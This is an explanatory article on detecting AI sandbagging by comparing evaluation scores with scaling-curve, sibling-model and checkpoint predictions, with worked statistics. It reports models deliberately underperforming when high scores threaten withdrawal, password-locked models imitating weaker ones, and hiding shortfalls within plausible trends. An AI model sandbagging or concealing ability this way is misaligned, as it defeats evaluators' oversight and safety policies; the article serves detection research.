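# Using scaling trends and sibling models to judge whether an AI model is underperforming

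## What an expected score is and why evaluators want one

Capability evaluations test what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. Developers, government institutes and independent researchers run them on large language models, often before release. Several developers have policies that require them to add safeguards if a model scores high on a dangerous skill, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. These policies work only if a model that has the skill shows it when tested. A model that scores below what it could score on the same task is underperforming, but an evaluator who has only one low score cannot tell whether the model is underperforming or lacks the skill. One way to address this is to estimate the model's expected score, which is roughly what it ought to score, using evidence other than the test itself: the amount of computation used to train it, similar models,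 and earlier versions of the same model.

Suppose a developer tests its new model on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks scored in a fixed way) of 200 programming problems. The model's benchmark score, the share of problems it solves, is 60%. Each of the developer's last three models scored higher than the one before, and the new model took far more computation to train. Extending a line through the earlier results to the new model gives 70%. The model scored ten points below that, which could have several quite different explanations.

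The model may simply be worse at programming than the trend implied. Developers change their training data and priorities from one model to the next, and a trend fitted to past results doesn't account for those changes.

The test may also be at fault. With 200 problems, a score near 60% has a standard error of about three and a half percentage points from chance alone, and software trouble can shift the score further. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) left two models out of its tic-tac-toe tests because timeouts either prolonged the runs or changed the scores from one machine to another. A sound test can also mislead if it is narrow. *An Introduction to AI Sandbagging*, an explanatory post built around imaginary cases, describes a model that programs badly in Python but well in other languages. Its Python score is correct, but anyone who treats that score as a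 measure of general programming ability will underrate the model.

Weak elicitation is another possible reason for a lower score than expected. Elicitation means the prompting, tools or further training that an evaluator uses to bring out a model's full ability. A model will often do worse when it must answer immediately than when it can reason step by step. Sometimes the training data is the obstacle. *An Introduction to AI Sandbagging* describes a hypothetical model whose training text happened to include many answers that weaker models had given to a well-known exam, so it reproduces their mistakes. The model still has the ability to answer correctly, and a little fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) would probably recover it.

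Refusals also lower scores, and they can be hidden. The AI developer Anthropic looked for hidden refusals while preparing the system card, or technical report, for its model Claude Opus 4. One test asked for detailed instructions for synthesising influenza. In about 2% of the reasoning transcripts, the model planned to give less detail in order to be harmless, even though Anthropic had trained the version being tested to be helpful without the usual safeguards. *Model Organisms of Sandbagging in the Wild* describes a mild form of this behaviour in everyday questions, where a user who mentions an upcoming bank robbery gets less thorough advice about antidepressants than one who mentions an upcoming exam.

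The explanation that worries evaluators most is that the model could have solved more of the problems but held back on purpose. Apollo Research, an outside group that Anthropic hired to examine an early version of Claude Opus 4, found that the model could do this when the material it was given implied that a high score would lead to its withdrawal from use. A developer can also make a model underperform on purpose. *An Introduction to AI Sandbagging* gives the example of a company that fine-tunes a highly persuasive model to do badly on the one persuasion test it knows a regulator will run.

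Sandbagging usually means underperformance that conceals ability from evaluators, though writers differ on how much intent the term requires. *An Introduction to AI Sandbagging* limits it to strategic cases, in which the model or its developer expects to benefit. Taylor and colleagues require only that a model conceal its true capabilities. The broader definition is better for interpreting scores because evaluators can't infer motive from a score. "Strategic sandbagging" can then refer to cases in which a model holds back to serve an aim.

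Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* distinguishes a model that hides an ability from one that kept itself from learning the ability by avoiding successful attempts during training. In the second case, a score of 60% accurately measures what the model can now do, so strictly speaking the model isn't underperforming. The score would still fall short of a prediction from training compute, because the prediction reflects what models of that scale usually learn.

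### What the answers leave out

Evaluators can observe how a model performed on a test, but they can't directly observe its ability, meaning what it can do. *An Introduction to AI Sandbagging* defines a model's actual capability as the best result it can achieve with the best elicitation techniques currently available. By that definition, discovering a better prompting method would raise a model's actual capability even if the model had not changed. The post therefore offers a more practical measure, which is what a well-resourced actor could get the model to do in a set period. It also cites a more concrete rule from Anthropic's safety policy, which counts whatever further training could achieve for less than 1% of the original training cost. Even under this rule, it can be unclear whether the model already had a skill, because fine-tuning can teach skills as well as reveal them.

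An evaluator who reads a model's answers sees the mistakes but not the better answers it could have given. Taylor and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), showed how little an evaluator can learn from the mistakes. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available model with 70 billion parameters, to imitate a related model with 8 billion unless its prompt contained a password. Researchers call such a model password-locked, and they can use the password to check what it can really do. One question given to this model, named Cedar, listed a clarinet, a couch, four chairs, five trombones and other items, and asked how many were musical instruments. With the password, Cedar correctly answered eleven. Without it, Cedar answered eight, and the smaller model answered six.

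In UK AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, a team of testers had 160 person-hours to find out which of five models were sandbagging. They worked mainly from transcripts and prompts, with some measurements of the models' internal activity, and ended up confident that only Cedar was fit to deploy. According to the paper, reading transcripts failed because the sandbagging models imitated real weakness so closely that they left no obvious hints.

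The rules of the exercise barred the testers from trying to work out which public model each test model came from, because they could then have compared its scores with those of the original. Cedar scored at least ten points lower on many of the tasks than it did when unlocked, so it would very likely have stood out next to an ordinary Llama-3.3-70B. Real evaluators face no such rule, and a developer in particular has access to related models.

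Other methods compare a model with itself. *Propensities Please* (2026) addresses the problem that sandbagging is relative to a capability that may be unknown. Its experiment first gives a model harmless questions without any special framing and keeps only those it answers correctly. It then presents them again as a proxy for a dangerous-capability test, with a warning that models that score too well will have some of their abilities removed. A lower score then suggests sandbagging, because the model has already answered these questions correctly. *Playing Dumb* uses pairs of biosecurity questions, one worded like an exam item and the other like a casual message from a user. Frontier models instructed to sandbag showed accuracy differences of over 50% between the two wordings.

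Both designs need the model to do its best in at least one condition, because a model that held back equally in both would show no difference. An expected score from outside the test avoids this problem, but it assumes that the reference models, whose scores set the expectation, did their best when they were tested.

### Three references

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Language models typically begin with pretraining, in which they learn to predict what comes next in a very large collection of text. Post-training follows, and much of it is now reinforcement learning (RL). In the version that Redwood Research describes, the model makes many attempts at a task, the developer's system scores each one, and further training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Developers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints.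 Sibling models come from the same developer and a similar training process but differ in size, version or final training stage.

A scaling curve is a fitted curve that relates training compute, or some other measure of scale, to a model's loss (its error in predicting text) or to its score on a benchmark. Reading the curve at the new model's compute gives an expected score. The gap between that and the result is the residual:

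residual = observed score − expected score = 60 − 70 = −10 points

How much a residual of −10 matters depends on how far such predictions usually miss. Ten points is a lot if the usual miss is three, but the evaluator learns almost nothing from it if the usual miss is twelve. Statisticians express this with a prediction interval, the range in which a new model's score should fall with a stated probability, such as 90%, if nothing unusual has happened. A dip is a negative residual larger in size than the usual error.

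An evaluator can get the expected score from three references:

- A compute curve holds the amount of training compute fixed and lets data, architecture, post-training and the developer's skill vary.
- Comparable models hold general strength, as other tests measure it, or the developer's methods roughly fixed, and let size and training history vary.
- Earlier checkpoints hold the model's architecture and most of its training data fixed, and let the amount and stage of training vary.

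The three can disagree, and a disagreement can be useful. If the last checkpoint before post-training solved 69% of the programming problems and the finished model solves 60%, a general weakness in programming is a poor explanation, and it is worth investigating the final stage of training or the way the finished model responds to the test. But a reference can also mislead. On the tic-tac-toe task, where the model has to win or draw against a perfect opponent, Taylor and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 97%, surprisingly high compared with much larger models such as Mistral-Large. An evaluator who used the small Llama as the reference would have wrongly suspected larger models of underperforming.

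### Proposals to use the trend as a test for sandbagging

Anthropic included a version of the idea in a set of sketched safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to use in a given setting. The sketches, which did not describe company policy, concern an imaginary developer whose model is capable enough to sandbag. Among other precautions, the developer runs each test on several sizes of model and looks for a sudden drop in performance as size increases. It also checks transcripts of failed tasks for refusals and fine-tunes the model on the test wherever possible.

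Anthropic (2025) ran the argument in the opposite direction with a real model, using a trend as evidence against deliberate underperformance. In its pilot report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4, it considered whether the model was faking its unreliability on long tasks. Opus 4 fitted a gradual trend across successive models, in which reliability was improving but still limited. If Opus 4 were faking, models would have had to move quickly from real unreliability to high reliability, and also gain the skill and inclination to fake the old level. Anthropic's later risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 also has an appendix on continuity with past models.

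A score below the trend is a reason for suspicion, and the Opus 4 argument also uses a score on the trend as a reason for trust. That second inference is open to objection because, as *White Box Control at UK AISI* points out, effective sandbagging would require a model to underperform by a plausible amount, and a published trend is a fair guide to what evaluators will find plausible.

The most explicit proposal comes from an informal discussion on an online forum. One participant had suggested measuring sandbagging as the gap between a model's score after fine-tuning on a task and its score from prompting alone. Another preferred to fit scaling laws across many benchmarks, such as board games, the ARC-AGI visual puzzles and the time-horizon test from the nonprofit METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete. The laws would be refit for every new architecture. This participant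 thought that a model that deviated from these scaling laws was probably sandbagging.

The second participant had two objections to the fine-tuning method. First, some models have already had so much RL on tasks such as coding (for xAI's Grok 4, as much compute as its pretraining) that a brief fine-tune is unlikely to bring out anything the RL did not. Second, a strategic sandbagger may recognise fine-tuning as training, perform well during it, and then underperform again when evaluated. Experiments support the first objection less than one might expect. Taylor and colleagues restored the full performance of their sandbagging models with a single correct demonstration from the relevant test, although they warn that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that sandbag for their own reasons.

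The scaling-law proposal overreaches when it infers probable sandbagging from a broken law. A gap in the training data, a faulty test, a clumsy prompt or a habit of refusing would break it too. Fitting the laws separately for each architecture also leaves evaluators with the fewest reference models when a new design makes the score hardest to judge. Another comment on the forum observed that benchmark results tend to fall along several straight segments with different slopes, and that one change of slope on METR's test came when developers began to use RL heavily. With only a few models on each segment, a low score could be a dip below the trend or the first point of a new slope. The same comment noted that GPT-5's measured time horizon of 137 minutes might have been 161 without spurious failures in the test, so a shortfall there would not have reflected the model's effort.

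Developers also use these curves to forecast what future models will be able to do. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, written in the voice of a developer whose models are still below the thresholds for serious danger, includes a commitment to develop scaling laws that forecast how much training compute would take a model past those thresholds. A forecaster accepts the scores of existing models and uses them to predict how a model that nobody has trained yet will perform. If the forecast is wrong, the next model's results will show it. An evaluator who suspects sandbagging already has the model and its score, but doubts that score. That doubt may never be resolved unless better elicitation raises the score.

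## How much a low score should change an evaluator's mind

An evaluator who knows a model's observed and expected scores can calculate how surprising the gap is, and from that, how much to raise the probability that something held the score down.

Suppose the programming test has 400 problems instead of 200. The scaling curve still gives an expected score of 70%, and the new model still scores 60%. Even if nothing unusual happened, the score could have missed 70% for two reasons. Models trained with the same amount of compute differ in ability, so the curve will be somewhat wrong about any one of them. This is the curve error. The 400 problems are also only a sample of the problems the evaluator might have set, and a model can be lucky or unlucky with them. This is the sampling error. For n independent items, each marked right or wrong, with p as the expected share of right answers, the formula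 is

sampling error = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.7 × 0.3/400) ≈ 2.3 percentage points

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting a standard error of this kind next to every evaluation score.

No such formula exists for the curve error. The evaluator has to estimate it from how badly the curve missed on earlier models, and 5 points will do as an illustration. If the two errors are independent, their variances (the squares of the errors) add up:

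standard error of the residual = √(5² + 2.3²) ≈ 5.5 points

standardised residual = −10/5.5 ≈ −1.8

If the errors follow a normal distribution, about 3.5% of ordinary models would score at least this far below their expected scores. A score of 60% falls just outside the 90% prediction interval (61% to 79%) but inside the 95% interval (59% to 81%), so whether the evaluator calls it a dip depends on which interval they chose. The 3.5% is the chance of a score this low if nothing unusual happened, but it is easy to misread as the chance that nothing unusual happened.

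### From a dip to a probability

To get that second probability, the evaluator needs a rival hypothesis and a prior, which is the probability they gave the rival before seeing the score. If the rival is that something lowered the score by 10 points, scores would spread around 60% with the same standard error of 5.5. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the observed score is under each hypothesis. A score of 60% is at the peak of the rival's bell curve but 1.8 standard errors below the centre of the ordinary one, where the curve has about a fifth of its peak height. The ratio is therefore exp(1.8²/2), or about 5.

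Bayes' rule then multiplies the prior odds by this ratio. With a prior of 1%, a ten-point shortfall raises the odds from 1:99 to about 5:99, so the probability that something lowered the score rises to only about 5%.

Now replace the scaling curve with a closer reference, perhaps a sibling model, whose own error is only 1.5 points.

| | Scaling curve | Close reference |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the reference | 5 points | 1.5 points |
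| Sampling error | 2.3 points | 2.3 points |
| Total standard error | 5.5 points | 2.7 points |
| Standardised residual | −1.8 | −3.7 |
| Likelihood ratio | about 5 | nearly 800 |
| Probability that something lowered the score (prior 1%) | about 5% | about 89% |

The difference is so large because the likelihood ratio grows exponentially with the squared residual. Halving the total error raises the ratio to its fourth power. Both reference errors are illustrative, and real ones have to come from back-tests. From either column, an evaluator can conclude only that something lowered the score, not whether the model did it on purpose.

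A longer test would not make the scaling curve much more informative. Unlimited items would eliminate the sampling error, but the 5-point curve error would remain, so the likelihood ratio could not exceed about 7.4. The evaluator would end up with a 7% probability that the model is underperforming, instead of 5%.

The prior matters as much as the likelihood ratio. Two of the five models in the UK AISI auditing game were sandbagging, so the prior for a model picked at random from that set would be 40%, and a likelihood ratio of 5 would raise it to 77%. Evaluators of a new commercial model have no such base rate, so two of them can reasonably disagree about how likely it is that the same low score reflects sandbagging.

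The likelihood ratio also depends on the choice of rival hypothesis. A rival that predicts exactly the 10-point shortfall the evaluator found gets the highest possible ratio, but nobody would have known to specify 10 points in advance. A fairer rival is that something lowered the score by an unknown amount, with anything from 0 to 30 points equally likely. The ratio then drops to about 2.3 for the scaling curve and about 180 for the close reference. These ratios raise a starting probability of 1% to 2% and 64%.

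Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, tried a likelihood-ratio test on simulated agents. Each agent faced 50 tasks and chose among five actions of differing danger, with each outcome scored from 0 to 90. If its running total reached a safety limit, the evaluators shut it down. Otherwise they let it act freely for a further period. An agent playing optimally holds back during the tasks to stay under the limit. The researchers compared its scores with those of an incompetent agent, which they assumed would always take the least dangerous action.

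With a limit of 500 points, the test separated the sandbagger from the incompetent agent almost perfectly. With a limit of 100, which leaves room for a single "extremely dangerous" answer, it became almost useless once the agent stood to gain 100 free rounds. Under a limit that strict, the sandbagger has to take the least dangerous action almost all the time, just as the incompetent agent does. If two hypotheses predict the same scores, the likelihood ratio is 1, and more scores of the same kind won't change it. The test also needed exact models of both agents, and nobody has either for a real language model.

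The figure of nearly 800 is also weak because it relies on the thin tails of the normal distribution. An evaluator who has estimated the error from only about six earlier predictions should use a distribution with fatter tails. With the usual substitute (Student's t with five degrees of freedom), the close reference gives a ratio of about 49, and the 89% falls to 33%. The scaling curve's ratio hardly changes, because 1.8 standard errors is not far into the tail. Evaluators therefore most need a long record of past predictions when they draw strong conclusions from large standardised residuals.

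### Correlated items and small tests

The sampling formula assumes that the 400 items are independent. Benchmarks often break this assumption by asking several questions about one passage or generating many variants of one problem. A model that misunderstands a passage tends to miss all the questions about it, so the test provides less information than 400 independent items would. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the standard error was three times larger when he accounted for this grouping.

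In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured how much a small mathematics model's score varied between draws of 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems generated from templates. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from only ten.

If clustering among the programming problems tripled their sampling error to 6.9 points, the close reference's likelihood ratio would fall from nearly 800 to under 3, and the 89% probability would fall to about 3%.

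Evaluators can often estimate, before running a test, how much noise comes from drawing its tasks from only a few sources. SWE-bench Verified has 500 software tasks from 12 code repositories. Qiu used the public results of ten earlier systems to predict how much noisier a 40-task test becomes when its tasks come from a few repositories. For tests that drew on at least two repositories, the prediction was typically within 3% of the median for 119 other systems, though individual systems varied a good deal around that median.

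The usual error bars are also too narrow for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests with known true scores and found that with 100 items, nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails completely for extreme scores. A model that solves none of 20 tasks gets a standard error of zero, as if its ability were known exactly. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, would put that model's true success rate between 0 and 16%. Calculating the sampling error from the expected score, as in the worked example, avoids the zero, but 20 tasks still provide little information.

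### Comparing two models on the same items

Much of this noise cancels if the reference model took exactly the same items, because a hard set of problems pulls both scores down together. The evaluator can then compare the models item by item. McNemar's test does this with two counts: b, the items that the reference model solved and the new model missed, and c, the items for which the reverse is true. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives the usual form:

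χ² = (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The calculation excludes items that both models solved or both missed, since they contain no information about a difference between the two.

Suppose a sibling scored 70% on the 400 problems and the new model scored 60%. If their successes were unrelated, they would disagree on about 184 problems, of which the sibling would solve 112 and the new model 72, and a paired test would give a χ² of 8.3. Related models usually succeed and fail on many of the same problems. If these two disagreed on only 80, with the sibling solving 60 and the new model 20, the gap would still be ten points but χ² would be 19. *PolyRoute* (2026) gives a planning rule based on this. The smallest difference that a paired test will detect 80% of the time, at a 1% significance level, is about 3.42 × √(d/n), where d is the share of items on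 which the models disagree and n is the number of items. For 400 items, that is 11.6 points if they disagree on 46% of items and 7.6 points if they disagree on 20%.

Models also give different answers to the same question on different attempts. Averaging several attempts reduces this noise, but pairing does not. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calculates the effect of using both on HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems. If the evaluator compares only overall scores, two models near 50% need to differ by 11 points for a significant result. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing plus averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4. Averaging helps this much because, on most of the benchmarks he studied, randomness in the answers contributed more to the paired noise than the choice of questions did.

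A significant McNemar result shows only that two models differ on these items. Siblings nearly always differ somewhat, and even training runs that vary only in their random seed can produce different scores. Pairing reduces the sampling error but not the reference's own error, so the evaluator still has to know how far apart such models' scores normally are.

The test is more decisive when one model takes the same items under two conditions. Taylor and colleagues required each sandbagging model in their game to score at least ten points higher with its password on at least one task, with a significant McNemar result at 100 samples. By the formula above, a gap of exactly ten points passes only if the two conditions disagree on 20 items or fewer. Only the password differs between the conditions, so a significant gap can be attributed to it. A gap between two separately trained models is harder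 to explain because they differ in many ways.

### Dividing the probability among causes

Any cause that lowers the score by ten points would produce the same 60%, so the dip raises the odds of each cause by the same factor and isn't evidence for one over another. The next table gives each cause its own prior. The numbers are again illustrative, and the last column adds to slightly more than 100% because of rounding.

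| Explanation | Prior | After the dip, scaling curve | After the dip, close reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 90% | 63% | 1% |
| Fault in the test or its software | 3% | 11% | 30% |
| Weak elicitation | 3% | 11% | 30% |
| Ability damaged by late training | 2% | 7% | 20% |
| Refusals | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| Sandbagging | 1% | 4% | 10% |

A model that is a slightly weaker programmer than its compute implied belongs in the first row, because the reference error is meant to cover ordinary differences like this. Sandbagging starts with a tenth of the probability that something lowered the score, and a better reference doesn't change that share. With the close reference, the evaluator can be 99% sure that something lowered the score and still put the probability of sandbagging at 10%.

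To change that figure, an evaluator needs evidence that is more likely under some causes than others. If the evaluator ruled out software faults and refusals by repeating the runs and reading the transcripts, the probability of sandbagging would rise to about 16%. Most of the remaining probability would go to weak elicitation and damaged ability, which are harder to exclude.

Damaged ability deserves its own row because ten-point losses of this kind do happen. For the auditing game, Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned one harmless model to overuse double negatives and another to switch languages occasionally while reasoning. Both lost about ten points on Intercode CTF, a set of hacking challenges. The researchers left that task out for both models because they couldn't reliably verify that a model had lost an ability rather than learned to hide it in some circumstances. They had the original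 models for comparison, but couldn't determine the cause from the size of the drop.

Multiple-choice tests are an exception, because a low enough score can rule out ignorance by itself. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows this idea from neuropsychologists, who use it to detect patients faking memory loss or other impairments. Someone who knows nothing should do about as well as guessing, and scoring reliably worse requires knowing which answers to avoid. On 400 questions with four options each, guessing gives 25% with a standard error of 2.2 points, so ignorance would be a very unlikely explanation for a score of 18%. The evaluator would not need a scaling curve or sibling model, but should first check for a faulty answer key. The method catches only crude sandbagging, and apparently not all of it. When the small models in the study were prompted to underperform, they tended to favour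 certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers.

### Searching many benchmarks

Developers often test a model on dozens of benchmarks. If 3.5% of ordinary results fall at least 1.8 standard errors short, 50 benchmarks will produce about 1.7 such dips on average, even if nothing is wrong with the model. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one would be 83%. A dip of this size is therefore very weak evidence of a problem if an evaluator picked it out as the worst of 50 results.

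The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. *Signs of Struggle* (2025) applied it to three pairwise McNemar tests, so it required a p-value below 0.0167 instead of 0.05. For 50 benchmarks the threshold is 0.001, or 3.1 standard errors. A score would have to fall 17 points below the scaling curve or 8.5 points below the close reference to reach it, so the ten-point dip remains significant only against the close reference. *LLMAdBench* (2026) uses Holm's procedure, which applies the same threshold to the smallest p-value and raises it step by step for the others. This gives the same protection against false alarms and misses fewer real effects.

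These corrections are conservative when errors are correlated across benchmarks, as they probably are here. A model that is generally weaker than its compute implies will fall short on many benchmarks, so a cluster of dips may have a single ordinary explanation. A shortfall confined to a few dangerous skills is more informative, provided the evaluator named those skills beforehand. With three benchmarks chosen in advance, the expected number of chance dips is only 0.1.

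### When there is no dip

A score close to the expected one is evidence against a large reduction, but only weak evidence against a small one. Miller's general rule is that the smallest effect a test will detect 80% of the time at the 5% significance level is 2.8 standard errors. This is about 15 points for the scaling curve and just under 8 for the close reference. If a model had really lost ten points, comparing it with the scaling curve would produce a significant result less than half the time.

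*Outcome Monitors* (2026), a study of how AI agents recover from tool failures, found differences of less than three points in its control experiments. With at most 114 pairs of results each, those experiments could reliably detect only differences of about 17 to 23 points, and the paper warns against treating the null results as proof that the conditions were equivalent. If a developer reports that a model is "on trend" without giving the prediction interval, readers cannot tell how large a shortfall the comparison would have missed.

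Underperformance in the reference models is a harder problem than wide intervals, which are at least visible. Suppose the last three models each scored ten points below what they could have, perhaps because the same clumsy prompt held them all back, and the new model does the same. The new model could have scored 80%, but the curve predicts 70% and the model scores 70%, so the residual is zero. This is good evidence against the hypothesis that the new model alone lost ten points, and with the close reference it would cut a 1% prior to almost nothing. But a zero residual is just as likely if all the models share the shortfall as if none of them has one, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the prior for a shared shortfall doesn't change, however many items the test has. A shortfall that grew slowly over several generations would be nearly as hard to see, because each low score would help to set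 the next model's expected score.

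## How closely training compute predicts benchmark scores

The 5-point curve error in the programming example was an assumption. Researchers measure the actual error with back-tests, in which they fit a curve to small models, predict a larger model's score, and compare the prediction with the result. Published errors range from a fraction of a percent to nearly 90 percentage points. Much of that range comes from differences in what researchers predicted, because loss follows training compute far more closely than accuracy does.

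### From compute to loss to accuracy

A developer usually trains a set of small models, known as a ladder, with the same architecture and data as the planned large model. The developer then fits one formula that predicts loss from the amount of training and another that predicts benchmark accuracy from loss. Applying the first formula to the large model's training plan gives a predicted loss, which the second formula converts into an expected score.

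OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has a simple version of the first formula, a power law in compute:

L(C) = aC^b + c

C is the training compute, and b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant c is the irreducible loss, which would remain however large the model became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, used a longer version that separates the number of parameters, N, from the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, D:

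L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Training compute is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so developers can use the same compute to train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of text. They often choose a smaller model than would minimise the loss for that compute, because small models are cheaper to run. A curve based on compute alone doesn't account for this choice, and will tend to overestimate these models' scores.

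Leaving out the irreducible loss has a similar effect. In *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026), a power law without this constant predicted a loss 0.50 nats (a standard unit of loss) too low for a model with 12 billion parameters. In the same paper, adding the constant cut the average prediction error on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, from 22% to about 6%. If the predicted loss is too low, the expected score is too high, so an ordinary model would appear to underperform.

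The second formula is a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve. With the symbols arranged so that accuracy rises as loss falls, it is

accuracy = g + r/(1 + e^(s(L − L₀)))

Here g is the score from guessing, r is the distance from there to the highest possible score, L₀ is the loss at the midpoint, and s sets the steepness. If p is the fraction of the way up the curve that a model has reached, a small error in the predicted loss changes the predicted accuracy by about

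error in accuracy ≈ r × s × p(1 − p) × error in loss

The curve is steepest halfway up, where p(1 − p) is a quarter, and nearly flat at both ends. For example, on a test with four answer options, g is 25% and r is 75%. If s is 12 and L₀ is 0.80, a model with a loss of 0.80 scores 62.5%, and an error of 0.02 in the predicted loss moves the expected score by 4.5 points. At a loss of 0.50 the model scores 98%, and the same error moves the expected score by less than half a point. A model is on the steep part of the curve while it is acquiring the skill, which is when evaluators of dangerous capabilities most need a reliable expected score.

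Even a perfect loss forecast would leave some error in the predicted benchmark score, because models with the same average loss can differ in accuracy. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that averaging hides changes in the loss on individual tokens, some of which help predict task performance. On multiple-choice tests, the score depends on how much probability the model gives to each wrong option as well as to the right one. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies this as the reason scores on such tests are hard to forecast.

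### Forecasts from a developer's own small models

OpenAI used both kinds of forecast for GPT-4. Shortly after training began, its researchers predicted the final loss on a collection of the company's own code, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI reported that the prediction was highly accurate but didn't give a numerical error.

The researchers also predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval's 164 coding problems from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. They skipped the loss stage and fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate, which is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed:

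−average of log(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI registered predictions of its performance on HumanEval, a coding benchmark. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how difficult they were for smaller models. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were almost as good, but GPT-4 scored below the prediction on the easiest group.

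OpenAI didn't explain this shortfall, but one like it can easily arise. Each group had only about 25 problems, and OpenAI noted that performance on a single problem sometimes gets worse with scale. Averaging logarithms also gives a lot of weight to rare failures. If a model solved 24 problems 95% of the time and the remaining one only 1% of the time, its ordinary average would be 91%, but averaging the logarithms would give the equivalent of a 79% pass rate. A single shortfall among six groups is also weak evidence.

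David Owen's 2024 study of benchmark predictability took the perspective of an outsider with access to published scores. As Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Sloth*, Owen modelled the score directly as a sigmoid of the logarithm of training compute:

score = σ(α + β log C), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

His best-performing versions used the same α and β for every family of models. An evaluator can therefore apply the curve to a new developer's model knowing only its training compute, but the prediction is less accurate because developers differ in how much ability they get from the same compute.

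Bhagia and colleagues had much better information. They trained 16 small "ladder" models, using four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and training each size on four different amounts of text. From these they predicted how two larger models in the open OLMo 2 family, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, would score on eight multiple-choice tests. Training the whole ladder used 3.2% as much compute as training the 7-billion-parameter model and 1.3% as much as training the 13-billion-parameter model. As an intermediate step, they predicted each larger model's task loss, which is low when the model assigns a high probability to the correct answer.

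The average absolute error was 3.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.2 points for the 13-billion-parameter model. If errors follow a normal distribution, an average error of 4 points corresponds to a standard error of about 5, the figure assumed in the programming example. But the conditions favoured accurate prediction, because the ladder models shared the targets' architecture and data, and the researchers tested the targets before their final stage of pretraining and any post-training. When the researchers predicted accuracy from size and data in one step, the average error rose above 30 points.

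The forecasts came within 2 points on four of the eight tests, including MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, they were too low for both models, missing by about 17% of the actual score, because the first formula overestimated the loss.

Bhagia and colleagues measured how much the largest ladder model's loss on each test fluctuated over its last ten checkpoints. Tests with larger fluctuations tended to have larger errors in the step from loss to accuracy, with a correlation of 0.82 for the 7-billion-parameter target. An evaluator could use these fluctuations to widen the prediction interval for a test before seeing the new model's score.

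Forecasts of loss have since become very accurate in good conditions. Delphi is a series of openly published models of increasing size, whose developers registered a forecast for their largest run, which had 25 billion parameters and used 10²³ operations. According to Marin Community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the description of one of the smaller models, the forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss and used 1/300 of the run's compute.

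The fitting method affects forecast error even on a ladder this uniform. *Meta Models* (2026) compared several forecasts for the seven largest Delphi runs. The Delphi team's forecast missed by an average of 0.018 nats, while a standard fit of the formula in N and D missed by 0.149, about eight times as much. So an evaluator who is told only that a developer used "a scaling law" knows little about how large the error might be.

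### How often accuracy follows a regular trend

Successful forecasts may come from tests that happen to scale smoothly. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study to see how common smooth scaling is. On 18 tasks (39%), accuracy improved along a nearly straight line after the researchers transformed the loss. On the other 28, it fell with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear trend, or showed no trend.

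Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, changed direction with scale in one study but improved smoothly in another. The studies differed in several ways, including model architecture, question format and the number of answer options. A developer who has shown that scores on a test scale regularly therefore has to show it again after changing the setup.

The 39% comes mostly from one collection of fairly small models, so it isn't a failure rate for evaluations of today's strongest models. The classification is strict and can count a task that follows a sigmoid as irregular, because sigmoids are hard to extrapolate. A narrow range of models can also hide a real trend. In one study, BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend only because the models' losses were too similar. But Lourie and colleagues show that an evaluator can't assume a benchmark has a regular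 trend if nobody has checked for one.

Some of the irregularity comes from poorly trained small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) varied how many combinations of training settings they tried at each model size, keeping the best. The scaling law for loss was not visible with 4 combinations, rough with 64, and accurate with 256. Small models are especially sensitive to these settings. About 8% of combinations came close to the best achievable loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million.

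A badly tuned ladder can distort the expected score in either direction, depending on which models the developer failed to tune. Better tuning would help a developer who controls the whole ladder, but not one who fits a curve to other companies' models. The paper also relies on an earlier finding that models with the same loss have the same capabilities if their developers used the same pretraining data, which is rarely true of models from different companies.

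### Tests that small models cannot do

The two-stage method has a different problem on hard benchmarks, where the small models all score near zero. Many different sigmoids fit those scores, including some that start rising soon after the largest of these models and others that start much later.

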